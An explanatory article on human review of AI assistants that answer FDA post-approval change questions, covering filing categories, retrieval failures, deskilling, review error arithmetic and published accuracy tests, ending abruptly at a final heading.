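# Human oversight of AI assistants that answer drug-regulatory questions: supporting or replacing experts, and the risk of lost skill

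## Drug-regulatory questions, the assistants that answer them and the experts who check

Drug-regulatory questions are about what the law and the authorities that apply it require of anyone who develops, makes or sells a medicine. Some are clerical, such as which form goes with a submission. The answers to others determine whether a factory may ship a product next week or must wait for permission.

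Drug companies and medicines regulators now put such questions to assistants. An assistant is built on a large language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more) and answers regulatory questions in prose, usually with citations. The reviewer is the qualified person who checks the answer and is responsible for its use. Reviewers work at both companies and regulators.

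### Who asks, and where the answers come from

In a drug company, most questions come from regulatory affairs staff, who prepare applications and deal with the authorities, and from the quality unit, which must by law approve or reject procedures, specifications and batches. Staff at the regulator face the same questions when they decide whether a company chose the right kind of filing. Companies also ask the regulator directly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a set of questions and answers on manufacturing changes, drawn from applicants' enquiries. The first question is whether the agency finishes its review of a 30-day filing within the 30 days.

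The sources differ in legal force. Statute comes first, which in the United States is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Regulations fill in the statute and also bind companies; the federal ones appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Guidance sets out how an agency currently reads the rules. It is normally a recommendation, and a company may take another route that satisfies the law, but there are exceptions. FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004), the main guidance on changes to approved medicines, is mostly advice but is binding where it adjusts the filing categories under the statute and the regulation. An NDA is a new drug application, and an ANDA is the abbreviated kind for generics.

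Precedent, meaning what the agency has accepted before, comes last. Much of it concerns a single product and sits in the company's own files. Ron (2025), writing from inside FDA, describes one form of it in *Evolving SUPAC for Today's Complex Products*. It is a document that lists the "established conditions" a company may not alter without a submission and gives the filing category FDA has approved for changing each one. An expert who knows such a document exists will open it before any general guidance.

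### One question, worked through

Suppose a firm sells a film-coated tablet in the United States and wants to move the coating step to a second factory. It asks which filing the change needs. FDA officials counted site changes among the more common post-approval requests, according to *FDA officials address common pitfalls affecting post-approval change applications*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff.

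Changes to an approved new drug application (NDA) are governed by 21 CFR 314.70. Its current text is in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, part of a continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the code. The regulation sorts changes by their potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. If the potential is substantial, the firm must file a prior approval supplement and may not ship the changed drug until FDA approves the supplement. If it is moderate, the firm files a "changes being effected" supplement. Under the 30-day form (CBE-30), it may ship 30 days after FDA receives the filing, unless FDA objects; under the immediate form (CBE), it may ship on receipt. If the potential is minimal, the firm reports the change in its next annual report, after making it.

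An expert gets from the question to a filing in roughly five steps.

1. Describe the change. Whether the second factory is a different site at all is lookup: under the 2004 guidance two US buildings count as one site if they share a registration number and the same FDA district office inspects both, and moving tablet production between them needs no report. Working out what else changes along with the address (the coating machine, the spray settings, the thickness of the coat) is judgement, and takes someone who knows the process.

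2. Find the rule. The regulation's own examples include no site moves, so the expert turns to the 2004 guidance, where the default for moving the processing of a drug product is CBE-30. There are further lists to check, such as the low-risk changes that FDA (2014) allows in the annual report. All of this is lookup, with one catch. The CBE-30 default covers only moves "not otherwise provided for in this guidance", so nobody can rely on it without reading the rest.

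3. Rule out the exceptions. FDA recommends prior approval if it has never inspected the new factory for this type of operation, if the factory is restarting the operation after more than two years, or if the factory lacks a satisfactory inspection for it under current good manufacturing practice (CGMP, the legally binding US rules for making drugs). It recommends the same for a formulation that modifies how fast or how fully the body gets the drug. Inspection standing goes by product type: in one of FDA's examples, a move of immediate-release tablets to a factory in good standing for capsules and powders still needs prior approval. This is mostly lookup, in inspection records as much as in guidance.

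4. Weigh the risk to the product. The firm must assess the effects of the change before it ships anything. For the data, the expert goes to an older document, FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1995), known as SUPAC-IR, from "scale-up and postapproval changes". For a move to another campus it calls for three months of accelerated stability testing on one batch, or up to three batches if the product has a short history, and for a comparison of how fast tablets from the two sites dissolve. Deciding what a difference in those results means for patients is judgement. If the assessment shows an adverse effect, FDA recommends prior approval whatever the lists provide.

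5. Choose the filing. When several changes come together and their categories differ, FDA recommends the most restrictive. Suppose the new machine lays a thicker coat, so that the film goes from 3% of the tablet's weight to 4.5%. SUPAC-IR assigns a film-coat change of up to one percentage point to the annual report, and a change of between one and two points to prior approval. The whole package then needs prior approval, although the move alone would have been a CBE-30. Applying the rule is lookup. The judgement was in noticing the coat.

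The firm's choice of filing category is provisional. Within 30 days of receiving a CBE-30, FDA can tell the firm that the change needed prior approval, and the firm must then hold the product back. If FDA later disapproves the supplement, it may order the firm to stop distribution. Choosing too low a category can therefore interrupt supply. A firm that already has approval for a protocol of tests for this type of change may be able to use a lower category, and filing in a higher one than necessary takes more time.

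### How an assistant produces its answer

A common design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first finds passages in a document collection and then writes an answer from them. The preparation happens before anyone asks anything. Software cuts the regulations and guidances into passages, often of a few hundred words, and a model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meaning get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector *q* in the same way and scores every passage vector *p* by the cosine of the angle between the two:

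similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The system gives the language model the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, along with the question and an instruction to answer from these passages and cite them. The model then writes the answer one word or word fragment at a time. Many systems add a keyword search, and some let the model search repeatedly or open whole documents.

For the coating move, a system that works well finds the sentence stating the default and answers "CBE-30", citing section VI.C.1.a of the 2004 guidance. That is right for a plain immediate-release tablet that goes to a suitably inspected factory with nothing else altered. But the exceptions to the default are in other passages, which a search based on similarity of meaning can miss. The warning about factories without a satisfactory inspection is at the start of the subsection, so splitting the text in the wrong place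 separates it from the sentence it qualifies. Reading whole documents helps with this, but some of the facts needed are in no public document, such as whether the coat delays release or which machine the second factory owns. Either the user supplies those or the assistant has to ask.

Five kinds of failure follow from this design, and the coating question can produce all of them.

| Failure | Example of an answer | What is wrong |
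|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage | Annual report, citing the item on moving a tablet operation to another site | The item covers ink imprinting, not coating |
| Outdated version | CBE, citing SUPAC-IR | The 2004 guidance replaced this category with CBE-30 |
| Invented citation | CBE-30 "under 21 CFR 314.70(c)(2)(iv)" | Paragraph (c)(2) ends at item (iii) |
| True passage misapplied | CBE-30, with the default quoted correctly | The tablet is a delayed-release one, so the move needs prior approval |
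| Missing requirement | CBE-30 for the move, with no mention of the thicker coat | The combined change needs prior approval |

Deleting old documents would not solve the problem of outdated versions here. When FDA issued *SUPAC-IR* in 1995, there was only one type of changes-being-effected supplement, but a 1997 statute led to two. A firm that reads the 1995 term in its present meaning would ship as soon as FDA received the supplement, up to a month too early. The notice that the 2004 guidance, *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA*, overrides earlier categories is in that guidance's introduction, so a passage from SUPAC-IR carries no warning. But SUPAC-IR is still partly in force, because the 2004 guidance leaves its composition categories in place and refers applicants to other guidances for the supporting data. FDA lists both documents as "Final". The collection therefore has to include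 both, and something other than the date has to determine which one governs a given point.

People struggle with this too. *AbbVie, Amgen, Lilly Lead Calls for FDA To Update Post-Approval Change Rules*, a trade-press article in BioSpace, gives the 1995 category for a move to a different campus. FDA acknowledges that later guidances may supersede or conflict with parts of the SUPAC series, as Gomez (2026) reports in *FDA Signals Potential Updates to SUPAC Guidances*. In March 2026 it asked companies whether they can work out the level of a change from these documents at all. In June FDA (2026) reopened the comment period. An assistant's errors ought to be compared with those of experts who use the same confusing documents, rather than with perfection.

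### Errors that pass the reviewer, and skills that fade

A wrong answer does harm only if someone acts on it. A commission error is acting on something wrong in the assistant's answer, as when a firm files a CBE because the assistant gave the 1995 category. An omission error is missing something that the answer left out, such as the thicker coat. The first four failures in the table lead to commission errors and the last to omission errors. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that a reviewer catches, and it probably differs a good deal between failures. Anyone who opens the regulation can catch an invented paragraph number. That check doesn't reveal a true passage misapplied, because the citation is real and the quotation accurate, so the reviewer has to know to ask about the tablet. An omission leaves the reviewer no sentence to check.

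Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough. It can lower the detection rate even when the reviewer has lost no knowledge. For example, a reviewer who would have asked about delayed release when working alone may accept a fluent answer with a correct quotation without asking. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026), a philosophical paper on medicine, distinguishes this distortion of judgement from the weakening of skills that people no longer use, although writers on the subject often use one name for both.

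Deskilling, in the narrower sense, is the loss of a skill a person once had, through lack of practice. Novices may instead never learn the skill, because the assistant did the work that would have taught it. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) call this "never-skilling" in *Deskilling dilemma*. For example, a regulatory associate who has only ever received the one relevant sentence of the 2004 guidance may not learn that the exceptions are somewhere else. Both problems can be detected by measuring unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without the assistant.

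Both of these papers are about doctors. Their definitions transfer easily enough to regulatory work, but El Tarhouny and Farghaly's article is an opinion piece, and they acknowledge that systematic evidence on deskilling is limited even in healthcare. Regulatory knowledge also goes out of date, which makes deskilling harder to measure. If FDA rewrites the SUPAC series, an expert who has memorized the old categories will do worse on a test of the new ones, with or without an assistant. Germenis describes a comparable case in medicine, where intact skills no longer fit because the disease categories have changed. A study that compares reviewers before and after they start using an assistant would have to separate lost skill from outdated knowledge.

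### Forms of oversight

Organisations can have a reviewer check every answer before anyone uses it, check only a sample (say, one answer in ten) while the rest go straight into use, or check only escalated cases. Escalated cases are answers that the system flags as uncertain, that a user disputes or that fall under a standing rule, such as one covering every question about a sterile product.

A little arithmetic shows how these differ. Let *N* be the number of answers, *e* the share that are wrong, *c* the share of the wrong ones that reach a reviewer, and *d* the detection rate. The number of wrong answers that get through is then

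*N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong answers she sees. Real error rates vary widely with the system and the questions. If she checks every answer, 20 wrong answers get through. If she checks a random tenth, about 47 do. If she sees only escalated cases, and the escalation rule flags 40% of the wrong answers, 38 get through.

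Sampling catches few individual errors, but its main use is to estimate how often the assistant is wrong, so that someone can withdraw or repair it. That estimate also depends on the detection rate. The reviewer in the example would find only three of the five errors in a hundred answers, and would report the assistant as better than it is. Escalation depends on wrong answers looking doubtful to the system or the user, and a correctly quoted passage applied to the wrong kind of tablet may look doubtful to neither. Checking everything may lower *d*, which the formula treats as fixed. A reviewer who reads hundreds of mostly correct answers may check the later ones less closely, and one who no longer works out answers herself may slowly lose the knowledge she needs to detect errors.

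Whether an assistant supports experts or replaces them depends on more than the form of oversight. An assistant supports reviewers if it helps them while they still decide each case and their number is not cut because of it. It replaces them if its output lets an organisation employ fewer reviewers or leave some answers unchecked. Sampling and escalation both leave answers unchecked, so they count as replacement, though the law may limit which decisions can go unreviewed. Checking every answer can be either. If six people used to research site changes and two now approve the assistant's drafts, a reviewer still sees each answer, but there are four fewer people who could notice the thicker coat.

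## The arguments for supporting experts and for employing fewer of them

Few people argue in print that drug companies should employ fewer regulatory experts. Much of the published opinion comes from firms that sell software and services to regulatory departments, and these firms tell the experts that their jobs are safe. IQVIA's *Human at the Helm* (2026) says the goal of AI is to free "the regulatory mind" instead of replacing it. RAPS's *Orchestrating an AI-first regulatory organization* predicts that staff will move from routine checks to strategy and taking responsibility for decisions. Al-Faruque's *Euro Convergence* (2025) reports that one speaker at a RAPS conference in Brussels expected "bionic regulatory professionals" to use AI to spend less time on some tasks and more on planning.

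Vendors need the goodwill of the departments that buy from them, and RAPS's members are the experts themselves, so both have an interest in forecasting that experts' jobs are safe. Their forecasts may still be right, but they aren't a reason for employers to keep those jobs.

### Backlogs, cost, consistency and accuracy

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, comes closest to stating the case for fewer people. It uses Anthropic's language model Claude to draft clinical study reports, which summarise a trial's results for regulators and can run to 300 pages. According to wallstreetcn's *AI has gained recognition from pharmaceutical giants!* (2025), a summary of press reports, documents that once involved more than 50 writers now need three, and drafting takes under ten minutes instead of about 15 weeks. Louise Lind Skov, who leads the company's technology strategy, said it could do the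 same work or more with fewer people. The company planned no cuts to its writing staff, but it did plan to hire less because of the tool, which counts as replacement even if nobody loses a job.

These figures are the company's own and cover only drafting. Working out which filing a site change needs is a different task, so there is no reason to expect the same ratio there. The cost comparison is also incomplete. Novo Nordisk spends less on Claude in a year than on one writer's salary, but Anthropic's customer story *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* mentions a development team of 11 people as well. Faster drafting speeds up only part of the process. According to Sadam and Roy, a Novo Nordisk manager said at a Reuters summit that the time from a trial's last patient visit to the first filing might once have been a year and a half, and that AI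 takes months off it. That saving is valuable, but proportionally much smaller than the saving on the draft.

The argument from backlogs is that rules are growing faster than staff can keep up. Shleifer, Teysseyre and Mukhtar, in *Agentic AI in Regulatory Affairs*, claim that nearly half of regulatory professionals lose two to three days a week just tracking changes, and that "headcount cannot scale at the rate complexity does". They work for RegASK, which sells a product for this problem. If they are right, companies have a reason to let assistants take on the extra work, but not necessarily to employ fewer people than they do now. Defenders of expert review often leave out the harm that delays can cause. While a question waits three weeks for an expert, a factory may stand idle or someone may guess, and an unreviewed answer on the first day could be better than either.

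On consistency, Anthropic describes the old manual process at Novo Nordisk as "prone to errors and subjective interpretation". The same is plausibly true of regulatory questions, where six experts might give two different answers about one coating change. But Novo Nordisk's consistency came partly from its experts. When one of them judged a definition of obesity to be good, the company had Claude reuse it in later documents. Consistency is also harmful when the shared answer is wrong, because the same mistake then goes into every filing. Six experts working separately would probably not all make that mistake, and their disagreement would alert someone.

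Models are becoming more accurate, which strengthens the case for replacing experts. Holmes and Victor report in *Ozempic Maker Says AI Is Finally Reliable Enough to Produce Sensitive Documents* that Novo Nordisk tested earlier models for years and found them so prone to errors that correcting a draft could take longer than writing one. The company changed its mind with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and models have improved a good deal since.

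Mike King of IQVIA makes the opposite case in BioSpace's *GenAI Is Not a One-Size-Fits-All Solution for Regulatory Operations*. He argues that models invent more when they have less data to learn from, that data on a company's products is scarce and private, and that the rules keep changing. Retrieval weakens this argument, because a model given the current regulation doesn't need to have learned it in training. The private data remains a problem. A case for experts that depends only on today's error rate will get weaker as models improve.

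However, an assistant can quote a trustworthy source correctly and still give the wrong filing, as it does for the delayed-release tablet in the coating question. IQVIA is therefore too optimistic in claiming that automation is safe if the data source is trusted.

### Skills that nobody missed

It may not matter if assistants make some expertise fade. The philosopher Appiah (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, points out that sailors gave up reading the stars for the sextant, and later the sextant for satellites. Drivers no longer have to be part-time mechanics, as Model T owners did. Each time, individual skill declined while overall performance rose. He thinks the useful comparison is between people who work with the tool and people who work without it. On that view, it is acceptable for a reviewer to get worse at unaided work if she and the assistant together do better than she used to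 do alone.

In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, a narrative review about orthopaedic surgeons, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) make the same point with calculators, which they say freed mathematicians for harder problems. They also argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only when a task is completely automated, because until then clinicians have to confirm or override each suggestion and keep learning as they do so.

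Losing a skill matters only if someone still needs it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, regard the loss as harmless when the skill is obsolete, and as a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. Remembering which subsection of the 2004 guidance covers site moves may well be obsolete, but reviewers still need to be able to notice the thicker coat as long as they are supposed to catch the assistant's omissions. This need for checking is also why the calculator comparison fails. A calculator is right practically every time, so nobody has to check it and people could stop doing long division.

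Oettl and colleagues' claim that deskilling needs full automation looks wrong. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who were supposed to check a program's output and lost their skills anyway. Oettl and colleagues also define deskilling to include decline through overreliance, which can happen with a tool that only assists. Their other main claim, that failure to acquire skill is a greater long-term threat than deskilling, is more worrying for regulatory departments. It suggests that present staff might cope well with assistants while their successors do not. However, the review is expert opinion from surgery and has no data on regulatory staff.

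### When review makes answers worse

When a reviewer disagrees with an assistant, the reviewer is sometimes wrong. Appiah describes an experiment in which people and a program sorted images of birds and looked for fake hotel reviews. People were better at sorting the birds, and people and the program together did better than either alone. The program was better at spotting fake reviews, but people second-guessed it too much and made the results less accurate. Neither task is much like reading a guidance document, but reviewers could lower accuracy in the same way wherever they are worse at the task than the system.

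The earlier count of wrong answers that get through assumed that a reviewer never spoils a right one. To drop that assumption, let *N* again be the number of answers, *e* the share that are wrong and *d* the detection rate, and let *f* be the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Suppose that she sees every answer, and that whenever she catches a wrong one she replaces it with a right one. She misses *Ne*(1 − *d*) of the wrong answers. Of the *N*(1 − *e*) right answers, she turns a share *f* into wrong ones. Adding the two gives

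errors after review = *N*[*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

Without review there would be *Ne* errors, so review reduces the number only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, that is, if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

The three cases below are illustrations with invented rates. Each has 1,000 answers and *f* = 1%.

| Assistant's error rate (*e*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Wrong answers missed | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review | Errors without review |
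|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 65% | 28 | 9 | 37 | 80 |
| 8% | 30% | 56 | 9 | 65 | 80 |
| 2% | 30% | 14 | 10 | 24 | 20 |

In the last case the reviewer corrects 6 answers and spoils about 10, so the organisation would have fewer errors without her. A more accurate assistant leaves fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil, so the reviewer must catch a larger share of the errors to correct as many answers as she spoils. That share is about 12% when the assistant's error rate is 8%, and 49% when it is 2%.

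This is probably the best quantitative argument for replacement, but it is sensitive to *f*. If the reviewer makes 0.2% of right answers wrong instead of 1%, the last case leaves 16 errors and review helps again. A firm might lower *f* by requiring reviewers to cite a passage before they change an answer. A firm that wants to stop reviewing because its assistant is 98% accurate also needs experts who can work out the right answers, because it has to measure *e* and measure it again when the rules change.

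The formula also treats every error as equally harmful. If a reviewer wrongly changes a CBE-30, under which the firm may ship after 30 days, to a prior approval supplement, the firm loses time. If she misses that a change needed prior approval, the firm may ship a changed drug that FDA has not approved. In the third case, review is still worthwhile if the average error she catches does more than about 1.6 times the harm of the average error she introduces. A cautious reviewer's mistakes may mostly be of the less harmful kind, though concern about supply could lead her to make the more harmful kind.

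Omissions are another complication, because *d* is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose that 60 of the 80 wrong answers in the first case contain a false statement, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. The other 20 leave out a requirement, and she catches 20% of them. She still catches 65% overall, but 16 of the 28 wrong answers she misses are omissions. Omissions are therefore more than half of the errors she misses, although they are only a quarter of the errors the assistant makes.

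Finally, the formula treats *d* as fixed. The first two rows of the table could describe the same department a few years apart, with the same assistant but reviewers who have become worse at checking it. Experiments can measure how often people accept wrong advice at a given time. An older argument about industrial plants gives the reason to expect that rate to change over the years.

### Bainbridge's argument

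In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined what happens to the operators of an industrial process when a computer takes over control. She started from the premise that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

An operator usually has to take over from an automated system when something has gone wrong, so she needs to be more skilled than average. But people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop a working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Automation therefore takes away the practice that would prepare the operator for the hardest cases, which are the ones it leaves to her. The problem can go unnoticed in the first generation of operators,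 because those who used to do the work manually still have the skills, but later generations can't be expected to have them.

Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators are also asked to judge whether the computer's decisions are good, even though the organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

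Bainbridge's operators had to act within minutes or seconds, and she noted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A regulatory reviewer with a question about a site move usually has days, so she can check the assistant's answer by opening the guidance or asking a colleague. But a complete check is slow because it means working out the answer again, and the assistant then saves her little time. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

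The argument about knowledge applies best here, because time to look things up only helps a reviewer who suspects there is something to look up. A department can also bring back the time pressure by giving each reviewer too many answers.

This is a problem for many people who say they want to support experts. In the BioSpace article, King suggests using AI to report safety events for products that have been on the market for decades, so that staff can concentrate on new or reformulated ones. RAPS similarly forecasts that people will move up to strategy. Both would take away the routine cases that people learn from. An associate who has never worked out an ordinary site move would have to start with harder cases, such as those involving a sterile product or a factory that FDA has never inspected.

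### Accountability, new cases and omissions

Someone has to be accountable for a filing, and a language model can't be. Appiah holds that when the stakes are real, skilled people must remain accountable and treat the model's output as a hypothesis to test. The accounting firm example shows why those people need to be skilled.

At a firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call AccComp, accountants from 2008 used a program that calculated the depreciation of clients' fixed assets (buildings, machinery, cars) and produced the tax reports. Although the accountants were legally responsible for those reports, they submitted them without further examination. When the tax office asked questions, one of them pasted in the replies that the program suggested. Legal responsibility did not make them check, so accountability is a reason to keep people who could work out the answer themselves, not just people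 who sign.

Another reason to keep experts is that some cases are new. An opinion article, BioSpace's *Navigating the FDA After the Storm To Advance Drug Candidates*, describes as a loss the departure of FDA officials who knew how to apply judgement when the science doesn't fit the guidelines. For a new kind of product, an AI assistant may have no relevant passage to retrieve. Experts can be wrong about such cases too, and a good model may reason about them well, but there are no established answers to check the model against, so nobody can say how accurate it is.

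By itself, this argument supports keeping only a small group of experts. If one question in twenty is new, a company could keep enough people to answer that one and let the assistant handle the rest. This is risky, on Bainbridge's argument, because the small group needs ordinary cases to stay good at the unusual ones. Appiah replies that reserve skills often need only exist somewhere in the system. The US Naval Academy, for instance, brought back basic celestial navigation in case satellite signals fail, though most sailors will never need it. AccComp tried something similar by making one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on. The others stopped paying attention or never learned the details, and then that accountant left. A reserve probably has to include more than one person, and its members have to practise.

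The firm's experience also shows why omissions are hard to catch. In 2015 its managers replaced the program with one that lacked the asset functions. The old program had automatically allocated the depreciation differences between the accounts and the tax reports, and after the change nobody did this. One accountant said they hadn't known it had to be done. The firm found the omission some months later, when the tax agency and clients asked about figures that didn't match. A reviewer who has never put together a filing for a site move could miss the thicker coat for the same reason.

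This was one firm, and its program was almost always right. The harm came when managers withdrew the program. An assistant that makes visible mistakes might keep its reviewers more alert. But the firm's work resembles regulatory affairs more closely than surgery or plant control does, because its rules change every year and need interpretation.

### How staffing cuts and skill loss reinforce each other

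Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened at AccComp with two feedback loops. In the first, relying on the program made the accountants' work easier and made them complacent. They no longer followed what the program did, kept up with the law or checked the reports. As their skills faded, doing the work themselves became harder, which made the program more attractive. In the second, performance was good, so managers saw no need to enforce training. Most accountants could skip the external courses, and nobody tested their skills.

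That model does not include staffing cuts, but they could easily be added. In the department where six people used to research site changes and two now approve the assistant's drafts, each of the two handles three times as many answers if the number of questions stays the same. They have less time for each answer and do less of the research themselves, so they catch fewer errors. With fewer junior posts, fewer people learn the work, and there may be nobody to take over when one of the two leaves.

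This can look like success in the department's own records if managers judge the assistant by how often reviewers correct it. In the first row of the table, a reviewer changes 61 answers in 1,000, of which 52 were wrong and 9 were right. In the second row, she changes 33. The assistant is as inaccurate as before, but recorded corrections have almost halved. A manager could reasonably conclude that the assistant has improved and that one reviewer would be enough, but relying on one reviewer would reduce the detection rate again.

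Total errors can fall during this cycle, even as the reviewers get worse, if the assistant improves quickly enough. Between the first and last rows of the table, the detection rate drops by more than half, but errors still fall from 37 to 24. Some organisations may accept that, although the total would be 17 with the old detection rate. They can make this choice sensibly only if they know the assistant's real error rate.

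Experts could answer a sample of questions before they see the assistant's answers, and then settle the differences. This tests the assistant without depending on how carefully anyone reviews its answers, and it gives the experts unaided practice. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Appiah recommends regular drills in which staff have to challenge the machine. It seems better to keep such drills separate from live work. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

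Testing reviewers' skills and giving them practice both take hours that the assistant was supposed to save. A firm that has already cut posts can't easily find those hours, so it would have to test its reviewers before deciding on cuts. It may have little incentive to do so while everything appears to be going well. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think that outside pressure, from the law or from professional norms, can make up for this weak incentive in some fields.

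AccComp recovered after losing its program. Managers made training compulsory, and the accountants studied the law, worked through example cases and reconstructed the old program's calculations from past client files. By the middle of 2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. But the firm also needed consultants from the program's vendor to repair the tax reports, and it still had a team of accountants it could retrain.

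## Accuracy tests of regulatory question-answering assistants

A firm that wants to employ fewer reviewers needs to know how often its assistant and its experts make errors on the same questions. Several published tests estimate the assistant's error rate, but none of them measures the experts' rate.

### FDA's test on its own guidance

The test closest to everyday regulatory work comes from FDA. Proestel, Jeng and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI*, loaded 711 guidance documents into a RAG system made by IBM. An analyst wrote questions and expected answers from about a hundred of the documents, and three clinical experts graded each response, first separately and then together. GPT-4 Turbo did best of the five models tested, all of which were available in September 2023. Of its 112 answers in the main test, 70% were fully correct, 17% were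 correct but incomplete, and 13% contained an error or nothing relevant.

Results had been much better in a pilot with ten questions, all of which both GPT-4 Turbo and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered fully correctly. A company that tries out an assistant on a handful of questions could easily be falsely reassured in the same way.

Only one of the 15 worst answers was a hallucination, which the FDA team defined as a clearly false statement without support in the text. In eight, the system had retrieved the wrong document or the wrong part of the right one, in three it had misread a table in a PDF, and in the other three the wording was poor or confusing. Of the 26 questions that asked for a list, 11 got an answer that was less than fully correct, compared with 3 of the 26 yes-or-no questions. Choosing a filing for the coating move is more like making a list, because the expert has to collect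 the default and all its exceptions. One question about "safety reports" got an answer that was right for reports after a drug's approval but wrong for those before it, and the system didn't ask which the user meant.

Proestel and colleagues concluded that the tool was good enough to find documents but not to answer questions without someone checking the source. Their error rate doesn't directly apply to manufacturing questions because they left out the guidances on manufacturing and CGMP, which clinical reviewers rarely use. The models are also three years old.

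An even older test is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Models*, a 2023 article for the drug-development association DIA, Balasubramanian reports asking GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 questions about 100 documents from eight health authorities. He rated about 77% of the answers accurate or close to it, but an answer could be graded "accurate" even if it left out some details.

### RegGuard

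If most bad answers start with retrieving the wrong passage, better retrieval is the obvious remedy. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant built with the drug company Roche that answers questions about regulations and the company's own procedures. It differs from plain RAG in two steps.

1. Cutting up the documents. Plain RAG often cuts text at paragraph breaks or after a fixed length. RegGuard instead splits a document into small units, turns each into a vector and joins neighbouring units with similar vectors into groups. It then compares each group with the next few, including ones that aren't adjacent, and merges groups *A* and *B* if the average similarity of their units is high enough:

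Sim(*A*, *B*) = (1 / (|*A*| |*B*|)) × Σ cos(*a*, *b*), summed over every unit *a* in *A* and *b* in *B*

A definition in the main text can then end up in the same passage as a note about it in an appendix.

2. Reranking the search results. RegGuard doesn't rely on vector similarity alone. It passes each of the best candidates, together with the question, to a small model that reads both at once and gives the pair a relevance score *s*. Yang and colleagues trained this model on about 4,300 question-passage pairs. During training, the scores for one question become probabilities,

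*P*(passage *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

and the training pushes the probability towards the passage that supports the answer and away from distractors, some of which come from the same document. The model can in principle learn to distinguish two clauses that use the same words but apply to different cases.

For the coating question, merging might keep the default filing category together with its exceptions, but only if they are worded similarly. A sentence about a factory's inspection record may not be similar enough to one about tablets.

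To test the system, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write 967 questions with reference answers from 139 of Roche's documents, in English and Chinese. A GPT-4-class model answered the questions, and software graded its answers. The table gives some results for each combination of the two additions.

| Version | Right file found, 3 passages retrieved | Right file found, 15 passages | Statements supported by the passages (15) | Similarity to the reference text (15) |
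|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain splitting | 69% | 60% | 85% | 0.91 |
| Splitting by meaning | 76% | 74% | 89% | 0.92 |
| Plain splitting, reranked | 73% | 78% | 92% | 0.94 |
| Splitting by meaning, reranked | 76% | 80% | 93% | 0.94 |

Both additions help, and with 15 passages they help most together. With plain splitting, however, the system found the right file less often when it retrieved 15 passages than when it retrieved 3. This result looks wrong because the best 3 passages should be among the best 15, so retrieving 15 should find the right file at least as often.

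The last column is more worrying for judging whether the answers are right. With 15 passages, the plain version failed to find the right file for 40% of the questions and the full version for 20%, yet their average similarity differs by only 0.03. This may be partly because several files contain the same information. But this measure also compares vectors, and "the firm may ship on receipt" probably has a similar vector to "the firm may ship 30 days after receipt". On the measure of supported statements, an answer that correctly quotes the CBE-30 default for a delayed-release tablet would score full marks even if that default does not apply to the tablet.

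Two compliance officers rated a random 15% of the questions and reference answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the reference answers an average of 3.87, so some of those answers had faults. They gave the questions an average of only 2.89 for relevance to real compliance work.

### Linking facts across the regulations

A related problem is that the rules on one subject are often in several places. In *RAGulating Compliance*, Agarwal, Jomraj and colleagues (2025) at the software company MasterControl tried to solve this, working with the electronic Code of Federal Regulations. They cite an earlier pharmaceutical chatbot, QA-RAG (2024), as a successful use of RAG on complex guidelines.

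Their system first uses a language model to reduce each section to triplets, short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "FDA – requires – submission within 15 days". Other software merges duplicates and standardises names. The system stores a vector for each triplet with a link to the sections it came from. To answer a question, it searches the triplets instead of the text, follows the links to the sections and combines these into one account. A model then writes the answer from that account. The search can therefore bring up sections that are far apart in the code but share a fact. In one of the paper's examples, several independent sections lead to the same 15-day limit for appeals.

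For the test, a language model wrote questions and reference answers from randomly chosen sections and the sections related to them. Average accuracy was 4.71 out of 5 without triplets and 4.73 with them, which is hardly a difference, although the paper claims the system outperforms conventional methods on complex questions. The triplets did shorten the average path between related sections from 2.0 links to 1.3, which might help a person browsing the rules.

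Agarwal and colleagues counted how many of the retrieved sections matched those the question came from, at three levels of strictness. Triplets did better at the strictest level (29% against 17%) and worse at the other two. Even in the best of these results, most retrieved sections did not match, yet the answers scored 4.7. The model may have needed only one good section, it may have known the federal regulations from its training, or the grading may have been lenient, but the scores don't show which.

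### What automatic grades measure

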